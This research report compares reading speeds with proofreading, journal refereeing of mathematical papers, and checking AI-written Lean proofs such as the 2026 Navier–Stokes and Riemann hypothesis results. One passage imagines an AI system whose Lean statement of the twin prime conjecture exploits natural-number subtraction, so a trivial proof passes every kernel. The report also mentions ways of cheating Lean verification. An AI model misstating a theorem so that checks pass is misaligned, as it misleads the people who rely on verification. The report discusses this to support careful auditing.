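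Even slow checking has limits. Some of the editors pointed out that a checker who uses only the writer's sources can miss errors in those sources, or other research that contradicts them. *Rolling Stone* had a fact-checking process when it published "A Rape on Campus", which it later retracted and which cost it millions of dollars in defamation suits.

### How much slower is checking than reading?

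*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and that most read between 175 and 300. The average is 14,280 words an hour, or 57 manuscript pages. The last column of the table divides that speed by each checking rate.

| Task | Source | Words per hour | Times slower than reading |
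|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading academic science | Editorial Freelancers Association | 1,500–2,750 | 5–10 |
| Proofreading standard text | Editors Canada | 1,500–2,250 | 6–10 |
| Proofreading difficult text | Editors Canada | 1,000–1,500 | 10–14 |
| Copyediting academic science | Editorial Freelancers Association | 1,250–2,000 | 7–11 |
| Line editing academic science | Editorial Freelancers Association | 1,250–2,125 | 7–11 |
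| Copyediting standard text | Editors Canada | 1,000–1,750 | 8–14 |
| Copyediting difficult text | Editors Canada | 500–1,000 | 14–29 |
| Stylistic or structural editing, standard text | Editors Canada | 500–750 | 19–29 |
| Stylistic or structural editing, difficult text | Editors Canada | 250–500 | 29–57 |
| Fact-checking a feature (*Discover*'s target) | Borel and colleagues | 124 | 115 |

The ratios for difficult text are somewhat too high, because people also read difficult text more slowly. For someone who reads at 175 words a minute, every ratio would be about a quarter lower.

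Reading a text once takes up little of an editor's time. A proofreader who covers 1,500 words an hour could read them silently in just over six minutes, or aloud in about eight at Brysbaert's average of 183 words a minute. The rest of the hour goes into rereading, comparing versions, looking things up and marking corrections. If the proofreader made only one pass, reading twice as fast would save about three minutes an hour.

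Brysbaert describes some old reading tests that show how fast people can read when they only have to spot an error. Students read short paragraphs and marked the one word in each that spoiled the sense. In one paragraph, somebody goes downtown to buy shoes but realises at home that they forgot to go to the flower shop for them. University students read about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were simple enough for primary school pupils. They read 212 words a minute on a test with college-level paragraphs, and on another test they read 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978.

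The slowest of these results, 7,800 words an hour, is still more than three times the handbook's top speed for proofreading standard text. But the students had a much easier job than a proofreader, who doesn't know how many errors there are. The students knew that each paragraph contained exactly one wrong word, usually near the end, and they didn't have to correct it.

Miles Tinker, a psychologist who used the easy version in many of his studies, objected to the harder tests because students could go faster by being less accurate. On his easy paragraphs, students found essentially all the wrong words, so only their speed varied. The harder tests also lasted longer, which may explain part of the drop in speed. The harder tests are more realistic for anyone planning a review.

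### Which errors get through?

Neither the association's chart nor the handbook's ranges include the share of errors that editors catch at those speeds. UC San Diego Extended Studies gives the trade's rule of thumb that a good edit catches 95% of the errors, which is a target rather than a measurement.

A yield of 95% is hard to compare with the 52% that programmers achieved when they reviewed their own C code at the recommended speed, because a misprint is visible on the page, while a programmer may have to work out what the code does before noticing a defect. An overall yield of 95% can also hide a poor result on harder errors. Suppose a manuscript has 900 misspellings and similar slips and 100 errors of meaning, such as a wrong word that is correctly spelled. An editor who catches 99% of the slips and 59% of the errors of meaning finds 950 of the 1,000, or 95%.

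Suppose a spelling checker removes 800 of the slips before the editor starts. The same editor, working just as well, finds 99 of the remaining slips and 59 of the errors of meaning, which is 158 out of 200, a yield of 79%. Text from a language model would pose the same problem, because language models rarely misspell words.

Experiments suggest that errors of meaning are harder to catch. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) asked 24 younger and 24 older adults to proofread text with both spelling errors and contextual errors, which show up only when the reader combines several words. She cites earlier research with young adults in which contextual errors demanded more attention, as did text that was hard to understand. A misspelling such as "vredict" looks wrong by itself, but in "the jury reached its verdict after a long trail", every word is in the dictionary. To notice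 the error, a reader has to remember "jury" and "verdict" on reaching "trail", but by then the reader has probably guessed that the word will be "trial".

In eye-tracking experiments, proofreaders likewise caught wrong words less often than misspellings. They also missed more errors in function words, such as "of" and "from", than in words that carry more of the content. Readers can usually guess the small words from the rest of the sentence, so they have less reason to look closely. But an error in a small word can change the meaning of a text, as when a contract requires payment "after" delivery instead of "before".

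Experimental evidence is mixed on whether writers are worse at proofreading their own work, as most of them believe. A plausible explanation for such a disadvantage is that writers know what they meant, so they see the intended word instead of the one on the page. When students proofread essays they had written 20 minutes earlier, they caught fewer errors than in unfamiliar essays by other students. Yet they did better than usual on another student's essay if they had first studied a correct version of it, perhaps because departures from the familiar wording stood out. A repeat of the experiment with a two-week gap suggested that the problem is extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself. More recent experiments found either no disadvantage for the writer or one small enough to be due to chance.

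Publishers still have good reason to give the job to somebody else. Borel and colleagues argue that a journalist and editor who have spent months on a story may be too close to it and may trust a poor source. They are concerned with people's judgment as well as their ability to spot errors, but the essay experiments tested only whether people noticed planted errors.

Publishers also use several readers in sequence but, as in code review, the second reader tends to miss the same hard errors as the first. In the example with 900 slips and 100 errors of meaning, a copyeditor leaves 9 slips and 41 errors of meaning. A proofreader with the same abilities would catch nearly all the remaining slips but only about 24 of the errors of meaning, so about 17 errors of meaning would remain.

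### Correcting translations

Translators were correcting the output of translation software long before language models wrote reports. They call this post-editing, and it is worth doing only if it takes less time than translating from scratch.

Translation from scratch is slow. In the 2026 chart, members who translate into English work at 2 to 5 pages an hour (500 to 1,250 words), and those who translate from English work at 1 to 2 pages an hour (250 to 500 words).

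Bolotin's records give some idea of how long repairs take. She worked at about 1,000 to 1,500 words an hour for clients whose first language was not English, correcting text they had written themselves or that had been translated badly. The midpoint of that range is about 1.4 times the midpoint for translating into English. Correcting a translation that needed only proofreading at the handbook's standard speed would be about 2.1 times as fast as translating. A very bad translation might need the handbook's slowest kind of editing, at 250 to 500 words an hour, and translating the text again would be quicker.

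These ratios compare different jobs, so they do not measure how long post-editing takes. Bolotin did not say whether people or machines had produced the translations. Her speed also seems to cover working out what the English was supposed to mean, but not comparing each sentence with the original. Reading the original as well would add about four minutes per thousand words, and finding the matching passages and weighing alternatives would add much more.

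Editors who don't compare a translation with the original save time but can miss the worst errors. If a medical leaflet says that patients should not take a tablet with milk, and the translation leaves out "not", the English sentence still reads well. An editor who sees only the English has no reason to question it, however slowly they read. To catch the error, they need the original or independent knowledge of the drug, so this part of the work is closer to fact-checking than to proofreading.

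The 2026 chart covers work done in 2025, when language models were already in wide use, but it has no category for machine-written manuscripts. Its rate for copyediting general non-fiction, 5 to 9 pages an hour, is close to the 5 to 10 pages that Enslen quoted from the association's older chart. Language models therefore don't seem to have made copyediting much faster or slower overall. The chart doesn't show whether machine-written manuscripts take longer to edit than others, because it averages them together.

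## How many hours do referees spend on a mathematical paper, and what do they certify?

Academic journals rely on referees, who are experts in a paper's field, to judge whether its claims are true and advise on whether to publish it. In most sciences, referees have to take the experiments on trust. But a mathematical paper contains its own evidence, the proof, so a referee with enough time could check nearly everything in it. That makes refereeing in mathematics the closest established parallel to certifying a machine-written proof.

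### Hours per review

Nearly all figures on referees' hours are self-reported. Ware (2008, *Peer Review*) surveyed 3,040 academics in many fields and found that reviewers spent a median of 5 hours and a mean of 9 hours on each review. In a 2011 article, he gives the mean as 8.5 hours, which may be the same result with less rounding. His 2015 follow-up survey also found a median of 5 hours.

The mean of 9 hours is higher than the median of 5 because some reviews take far longer than the rest. Estimating total time requires a mean, and this one gives 900 hours for 100 reviews. That is probably too high, because the mean counts each reviewer once, however many reviews they wrote, and frequent reviewers spent considerably less time on each review. People who had written at least six reviews in the past year made up 44% of the reviewers but wrote 79% of the reviews. If they averaged 6.5 hours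 per review and everyone else averaged 11, the mean would be 9 hours per reviewer but only 7.4 per review.

Later surveys give similar or slightly lower figures. *Global State of Peer Review 2018*, from Publons, a company that keeps records of peer reviews, gives a median of 5 hours for 2016. *Scientific sinkhole*, an estimate of what peer review costs, gives a median of 4 hours for a first review and 2 hours for a revised version. Its researchers found respondents through other respondents, so the sample may not be typical. In SciPinion's *scipoll insights the current state of scientific peer review activity*, 41% of reviewers said they typically spend 2 to 4 hours, 31% 4 to 8 hours, and 22% more than 8. If the remaining 6% spend less than 2 hours, the median is just over 4.

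Only rough estimates exist for mathematics alone. The best come from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), which draws on interviews with 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 people who worked for the journals' publishers. They said refereeing a paper took them 8 to 10 hours on average, though many also remembered papers that had taken much longer. One said 50 hours was not unusual, and another had once spent about six weeks on a paper, doing nothing else. These figures are recollections, mostly from people who edit highly ranked journals, and the study does not report how the answers were distributed.

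Rowland (2024), a mathematician who has refereed over 90 papers, says in *How to referee a math paper* that he can spare a few days for each or, more realistically, a few hours.

| Source | Reviewers | Median hours | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ware | Academics in many fields | 5 | Mean of 9 |
| Publons | Reviewers in many fields, 2016 | 5 | None given |
| *Scientific sinkhole* | Survey respondents, first reviews | 4 | Middle half took 3–6 |
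| SciPinion | Poll respondents | Just over 4 (estimate) | 22% spend more than 8 |
| Greiffenhagen | Mathematicians, mostly journal editors | Not reported | 8–10 on average, sometimes 50 or more |
| Rowland | One mathematician | Not reported | Hours, or at most a few days |

Longer reviews also occur in fields other than mathematics. The Unjournal commissions assessments of research outside the usual journals, and Reinstein (2025) reports in *Inside The Unjournal* that its evaluators spent a median of 8 hours and a mean of 9.6.

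Although mathematicians seem to spend longer on each review, a mathematical paper may get fewer expert hours in total. The editors in Ware's survey assigned about 2.3 reviewers to each paper, which at a mean of 9 hours each comes to about 21 reviewer-hours. Mathematics editors usually ask for one full report, which takes 8 to 10 hours, because they regard a second as a waste of scarce time. Papers with especially important results get more. Before anyone checks a result, top journals may also ask several senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether it matters.

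### Months of waiting

When an author waits nine months for a decision, referees may spend only a small part of that time checking the proof. According to Publons, reviewers in all fields take a median of 16.4 days to return a review after agreeing to write it. That is about 12 working days, or 94 working hours, of which they spend about 5 reviewing.

Publons also estimated that researchers worldwide spent 2.9 million days reviewing in 2016, and that the waits for their reviews added up to 260 million days. The first figure only makes sense if a day means 24 hours of work; in eight-hour days, it would be about 8.6 million. The wait was about 90 times as long as the work. Both totals rest on a rough guess that researchers wrote 13.7 million reviews that year, but the ratio doesn't, because the number of reviews cancels out.

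Mathematics had the second-longest median review time of the 21 fields that Publons compared, and its review times rose between 2013 and 2017 while the overall median fell. At the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, the time from submission to acceptance was 321 days in 2023 and 265 days in 2025, according to the society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025). A full-time worker would put in about 1,500 hours in 265 days, so if one referee spent 10 hours on the first report, counting the whole period as checking time would overstate the work about 150 times.

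The society attributes much of the improvement to a new editorial structure, in which section editors work under managing editors. Proofs presumably did not become easier to check in those two years, so most of the 56 days saved must have been waiting time.

Much of the delay comes from finding a referee. In 2017, editors across all fields had to send an average of 2.4 invitations to get one review, up from 1.9 in 2013. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that for some mathematical papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details. A referee who accepts may then leave the paper untouched for weeks. Rowland suspects that some put it off for months because they dread having to certify that the proof is correct. Once the report arrives, the authors need time to revise, and the referee has to read the new version. Some journals also have a backlog of accepted papers,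 which can delay publication by more than a year after the checking is over.

Editors can shorten the wait for reviews without asking reviewers to do less work. Publons cites research in which shorter deadlines led reviewers to finish sooner, with little effect on the share who completed their reviews.

Some long waits do include a lot of reading, though. One referee whose report is in Greiffenhagen's collection read a dense 53-page paper over several months and concluded that the proofs were correct. At 40 hours a week, the interviewee who did nothing else for six weeks would have spent 240 hours on one paper.

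### What do referees actually read?

A referee who spends 8 to 10 hours on a 34-page paper, which one interviewee called very long for mathematics, covers about four pages an hour. That is close to the speed of copyeditors working on difficult prose. Nobody could verify every step of a research proof at that speed unless they already knew most of the ideas.

Most referees don't try to read a paper line by line. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that doing so is a poor way to find out whether a paper is fundamentally correct. They first look for the outline of the argument and mark off the steps they could prove themselves by known methods, then concentrate on the steps they don't see how to prove. A referee who has worked on the same problem may know where the difficulty must lie. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because the crucial step had to be there.

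Referees also look closely at anything suspicious. A theorem may seem too strong for the methods used to prove it, or a small lemma (an intermediate result) may conflict with what they know from other papers. A change in the writing, such as a sudden drop in detail, can also be a warning.

Referees give the plausible parts much less attention. The interviewee with the 34-page paper read the first part carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second. This is an efficient way to use a few hours, but it can miss errors, because authors make mistakes in places they consider obvious, and an expert with the same training may find those places obvious too.

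The fraction of a paper that referees read carefully (f in the formula for hours) is therefore well below one, and nobody records how far below. A referee who spends 8 hours on the 5 crucial pages of a 34-page paper and 2 hours on the other 29 averages 3.4 pages an hour, but spends over an hour and a half on each crucial page and about four minutes on each of the others. Checking the whole paper as closely as the crucial pages would take 54 hours, more than five times the 10 hours that the average rate implies.

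The author's reputation also affects how closely a referee reads. Most mathematics journals let referees see who wrote the paper, and interviewees admitted that they check established authors less strictly than people who have just finished a PhD. They said the system would break down if every paper got the strictest treatment. But they pay more attention when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area, and some authors are known for careless papers. Editors also know that relying on reputation can fail badly when an excellent mathematician makes a subtle mistake in proving something that everyone already believes.

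Standards also vary between referees and journals. Some editors receive reports that discuss only the first half of a paper, and if they have already kept the author waiting a long time, they may publish the paper anyway. Several editors said that referees for lesser journals check much less. One disagreed, saying that those journals often ask less prominent mathematicians, who have more time.

Smaller studies that Greiffenhagen cites had similar findings. In a survey of 13 editors, only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. A survey of 54 mathematicians found wide differences in whether they checked every detail themselves.

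Rowland goes further and argues that referees should mostly stop trying to certify proofs. He says he usually cannot certify one, because the authors have spent months on an argument that he has only hours to understand. He thinks referees help more by pointing out confusing notation, missing examples and ideas the authors forgot to explain. He compares a referee who checks every proof to a reviewer of a particle physics paper who repeats the experiment.

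Many of the editors would reject that comparison because they think a referee can repeat the work in a mathematics paper by reading it, unlike the work in a physics paper. Both sides may be right, since a referee who is able to check a proof may not have the time. Rowland would still try examples to check whether the theorems are true as stated. He has seen quite a few false theorem statements in submitted and published papers, usually because the authors hadn't written what they meant. An example can expose such a mistake in minutes, while someone reading the proof line by line may make the same mistake as the authors.

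### How much certainty does acceptance add?

The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed hold the author mainly responsible for correctness and expect the referee to be reasonably convinced. In their reports, some referees certify that everything is correct, while others write that the results seem correct or admit that they did not check every detail. One interviewee said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", and another said that a paper that passes is "pretty plausible".

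No one has measured how many errors referees catch in mathematical papers. Interviewees said that referees rarely discover a mistake that destroys a result. That could mean most submitted papers are sound, or that referees miss most fatal errors. Asking for only one report makes it harder to tell which, because there is no second reader's list of errors to compare.

Referees more often find a gap, a step they cannot follow from what the author has written. Every readable proof leaves out routine steps, so the referee often can't tell whether a gap needs only an extra paragraph or hides a fatal error. In one second-round report, a referee wondered why they had objected to a step that now looked straightforward. Authors can usually fill a gap, but some withdraw the paper, and occasionally the author and referee cannot agree.

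Disagreements over whether a proof is correct can last for years. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and in 2021 a peer-reviewed journal where he is chief editor published it. Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, have argued that it is not a proof, and mathematicians remain divided.

How far readers can trust a referee's approval depends on how many submitted papers are wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 submitted papers have a fatal error, and that referees catch half of these and accept all the sound papers. They accept 950 papers, of which 50 are wrong, so the chance that a paper is correct rises from 90% to about 95%. If 500 of the 1,000 had a fatal error, equally careful referees would accept 750, of which 250, or one in three, would be wrong. Light refereeing therefore works only if authors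 have already done most of the checking.

Readers do some of the checking after publication, typically finding mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way. Several interviewees said that authors themselves find most of the errors. One had to withdraw his own paper from a leading journal after spotting, in the final proofs, a serious mistake that the referee had missed. A paper that nobody uses doesn't get tested this way, so the lack of reported errors is only weak evidence that it is correct. By 1935, Maurice Lecat had collected 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

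### Two proofs that received much more checking

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem was refereed more closely than usual. Greiffenhagen cites Simon Singh's account, in which two referees needed a whole summer to understand the proof and e-mailed Wiles questions every day. The actual hours are unknown, but if both referees had worked full-time for 13 weeks, they would have spent 1,040 hours, about a hundred times the usual figure.

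Wiles easily answered most of the referees' questions. Then one referee, Nick Katz, reached a step that Wiles could not justify, and it turned out to be a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the problem when Wiles explained the proof in a course of lectures, but as a referee he had to understand each step well enough to approve it. Wiles later repaired the proof with the help of Richard Taylor, a former student.

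Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture received an even more thorough check, and no journal organised it. The conjecture, which dates from 1904, says that if a three-dimensional space is finite and has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point, then the space is essentially a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003, totalling only 68 pages, and never submitted them to a journal.

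Three pairs of mathematicians spent much of the next three years working out the details of Perelman's papers. In 2006, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott released about 200 pages of notes, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account of more than 300 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book of about 500 pages. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be repaired with Perelman's own methods.

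The three pairs together wrote about 15 pages for every page of Perelman's, although their accounts overlap and include background material. They did not publish their hours. If each of the six had spent only a tenth of their working time on this for three years, at 1,800 working hours a year, the total would be about 3,200 hours, or nearly 50 for each of Perelman's pages. That is only a guess to show the scale, and it includes time spent writing as well as checking.

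In 2010, the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Perelman its million-dollar prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture, but he declined it. Besides publication in a peer-reviewed journal, the institute's rules call for a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Some mathematicians, including Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, want proofs that a computer can check instead.

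### Errors that expert vetting missed

A recent audit gives an unusually precise count of the errors expert mathematicians left in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this set of several hundred original problems to test AI systems. Mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts vetted them. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can check an AI system's answer against it. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level.

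Epoch AI found the errors when it re-examined the problems with the help of AI. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changes were as follows, with the original totals and percentages calculated from the published counts:

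| Problems | Original number | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The research-level (Tier 4) problems were no more likely to need a change than the easier ones. But Epoch AI removed over a third of the affected Tier 4 problems instead of correcting them, compared with only 4% of those affected in the lower tiers, perhaps because the Tier 4 problems were harder to correct.

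Earlier human checks had found that about one problem in 20 needed correction, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post and so a weak source. If those checks covered similar problems and counted errors in the same way, they caught only about an eighth of what the later audit found.

The 42% is the share of problems that still had errors after vetting. The share of errors that vetting missed is unknown, because Epoch AI has not said how many the experts caught before the first release. The figure also doesn't suggest that 42% of published theorems are false. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. A calculation slip that makes a benchmark answer wrong might be easy to fix in a published proof without changing the theorem.

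AI systems scored higher on the corrected version, although their ranking stayed about the same. One likely reason is that some of their correct answers had been marked wrong because the official answers were wrong. If so, the mathematicians had approved wrong answers to problems that AI systems could solve.

A checker who follows the author's solution can easily repeat the author's mistake. Solving the problem independently is a stronger test, but Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. At an average of five hours each, solving all 350 problems once would have taken 1,750 hours.

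## What has it cost to check machine-written proofs?

Thomas Hales began to want computer-checkable proofs after referees failed to certify his own. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). A referee could follow every line of the text and still have to trust the programs' results.

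The journal that considered the proof appointed a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The number of hours they spent is unknown. The full proof did not appear until 2006. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) attributes the delay to the referees' difficulty in verifying a complex computer proof.

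In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, in which a program checks every inference back to the axioms of mathematics. He forecast about 20 years of work, or 36,000 hours at 1,800 hours a year, which is only a rough guide to the labour involved. A team of more than 20 people finished the proof in 2014.

Running the check took very little time compared with writing the proof. A computer with a 2 GHz processor could verify the main statement in about five hours, or in forty minutes after conversion to another format. Those times exclude three heavy calculations on which the conjecture also depends. Even so, nearly all the human work in Flyspeck went into writing the proof.

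### What a proof assistant checks

Programs called proof assistants check formal proofs. Flyspeck used two of them, HOL Light and Isabelle, and most of the recent AI-written proofs use a third, Lean. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in the program's own language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

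The kernel is also software, and Lean has had bugs. The usual safeguard, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

No matter how many kernels accept a proof, a human auditor still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This means reading the statement and every definition it relies on. If the statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, the large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users share, the auditor may have only a few new lines to read. Any definitions the author has added need checking too.

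Suppose an AI system claims to have proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Its Lean file proves this theorem:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

In words, for every N there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. On paper, this correctly states the conjecture. Primes above 2 are odd, so two different ones are at least 2 apart, and the inequality means they are at most 2 apart.

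But the symbol ℕ declares p and q as natural numbers. When a subtraction of natural numbers would give a negative result, Lean returns 0 instead, so 11 − 29 is 0, and the last condition holds whenever p is smaller than q. To prove the theorem, the AI system only has to pick a prime above N and then a larger one, and Euclid showed that both always exist. Every step is valid, and every kernel would accept the proof. Declaring p and q as integers instead corrects the statement, and the easy proof no longer works.

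A number theorist who had never used Lean might well approve this theorem, because the formula is correct in ordinary arithmetic. Auditors need to understand both the mathematics and the proof assistant's conventions, which limits how many people can do the job.

Similar mistakes happen in practice. In January 2026, users of Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's discussion forum, examined a Lean repository whose author claimed to have solved a problem about smooth solutions of an equation. One user noticed that the definition of a solution put no condition on its domain, the set of points where the solution is defined. The domain could therefore be empty, leaving no points where the equation could fail. The author seemed to think that certain default values in the definition were fixed, but anyone using the definition could replace them with anything.

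A tool called Comparator can catch some of these problems. Someone other than the proof's author writes the target theorem, and Comparator tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. One user on Lean Zulip (2025) recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, the community immediately found several ways to cheat it. Comparator makes cheating harder, but people still have to state the target theorem correctly.

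### Navier–Stokes

AI-written Lean proofs of open problems began to appear in 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Lean FRO, which develops Lean, records that a "vibe-coded" Lean proof resolved number 707 in October 2025. Vibe-coding means describing what a program should do and letting an AI model write it. Lean FRO's timeline does not give the hours spent checking the result.

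OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September 2026, announcing in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its AI system had resolved a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed of a fluid in an initially smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time.

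*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours, using the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Both figures are elapsed machine time, so neither shows how much expert labour the check required.

Mathematicians quickly accepted the result as probably correct, mainly because of the Lean proof. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees correctness. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, confirmed that the code compiled and said the community seemed to agree on that basis that the proof was correct. Compiling tests only the steps, so confidence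 in the result also depends on somebody having compared the formal statement with Clay's problem. NPR does not report who did that or how long it took.

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI's proof allows an outside force to push the fluid. Clay's official description lists four ways to win the prize, and two of them permit such a force, so the proof answers the question as Clay posed it. It does not show whether a fluid can break down without any force. Someone who read only that an AI system had solved Navier–Stokes could easily think it had proved more than it did.

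Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. In November two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force, but left out a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully check the proof until the file appeared.

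### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-documented check of a machine-written proof so far took place that same month. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula that governs how prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of one half. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

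The next day Lean's users certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported success and produced identical copies of the raw proof.
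3. The code proves that exact statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the target, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. This addresses much of the worry about cheating.

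Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks he ran with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One kernel took only 28 minutes and another just over three minutes, each on a machine running at least 64 threads. Lean's own kernel, which uses a single thread, had not finished when he last updated the log, on the evening of the announcement.

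An expert still had to interpret some of the results. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded one checker's default step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because it used a type of definition they did not support. A newcomer might have mistaken either result for an error in the mathematics.

Auditing the statement was also quick, but only because most of the work was already done. Mathlib's one-line version states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The expression −2(n + 1) covers the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, while Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

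Someone who knows both Lean and number theory could read that line in a minute or two. But the line relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which relies on many other definitions. The file containing Sutherland's five target theorems and all their dependencies has 51,692 entries. Many of these are presumably lemmas that a kernel can check, but auditing all the definitions from scratch would still take a long time. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement and the theory behind it in a journal more than a year before the proof appeared. The certification took a day of elapsed time because it could draw on this earlier work. Nobody has published the reviewer-hours for the certification or for the earlier work.

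### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published its largest release of proofs, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

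One day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify conditions. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the error rate may differ because it is unknown how many manuscripts anyone had checked by then. The FrontierMath audit also suggests that the first corrections to a collection can be a poor guide to its quality.

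The withdrawals suggest that errors in such a collection come in clusters. A single sign error led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts, presumably because all three relied on the same argument. If so, experts could save time by first checking the results that others in the same family depend on.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in October. If each of the 372 families has one main result, people still had to check the arguments for about 216 results. The other 156 or so needed an audit of their statements, but Techno-Science does not indicate how many had received one.

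No outside body had approved the collection either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the mathematicians on an advisory panel OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. The panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts or the model's name. Knowing how many problems the model failed to solve could help a checker judge how suspicious to be, though none of this information would make a proof correct.

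### Three ways to check a proof

A mathematician can check a proof by refereeing it, by rewriting it in a formal language, or, if a machine has already formalized it, by auditing the formal statement. The available figures vary greatly in quality.

| Task | Published figure | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Refereeing an informal proof | 8–10 hours per paper | Journal editors' recollections |
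| Writing a formal proof by hand | 40 hours per textbook page (Thakker) | A rule of thumb |
| Writing a formal proof by hand | 20 years of work for the Kepler conjecture | Hales's forecast |
| Auditing the statement of a machine-written proof | One day for the Riemann hypothesis (Lean and Mathlib communities) | Elapsed time, including the machine checks |

Refereeing is the only kind of checking with anything like a measurement in expert hours, and those hours are self-reported. The rule of thumb for writing formal proofs comes from *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026), a post on a commercial blog. It says that formalizing a textbook page has historically taken 40 hours, and that OpenAI's 17 hours are a reduction of about 10,000 times. At 40 hours per page, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 6,640 hours, about 390 times as long as 17 hours, so these figures alone don't support the claim.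 They also compare people's working hours with a machine's elapsed time, and a page of a research paper is usually much denser than a textbook page.

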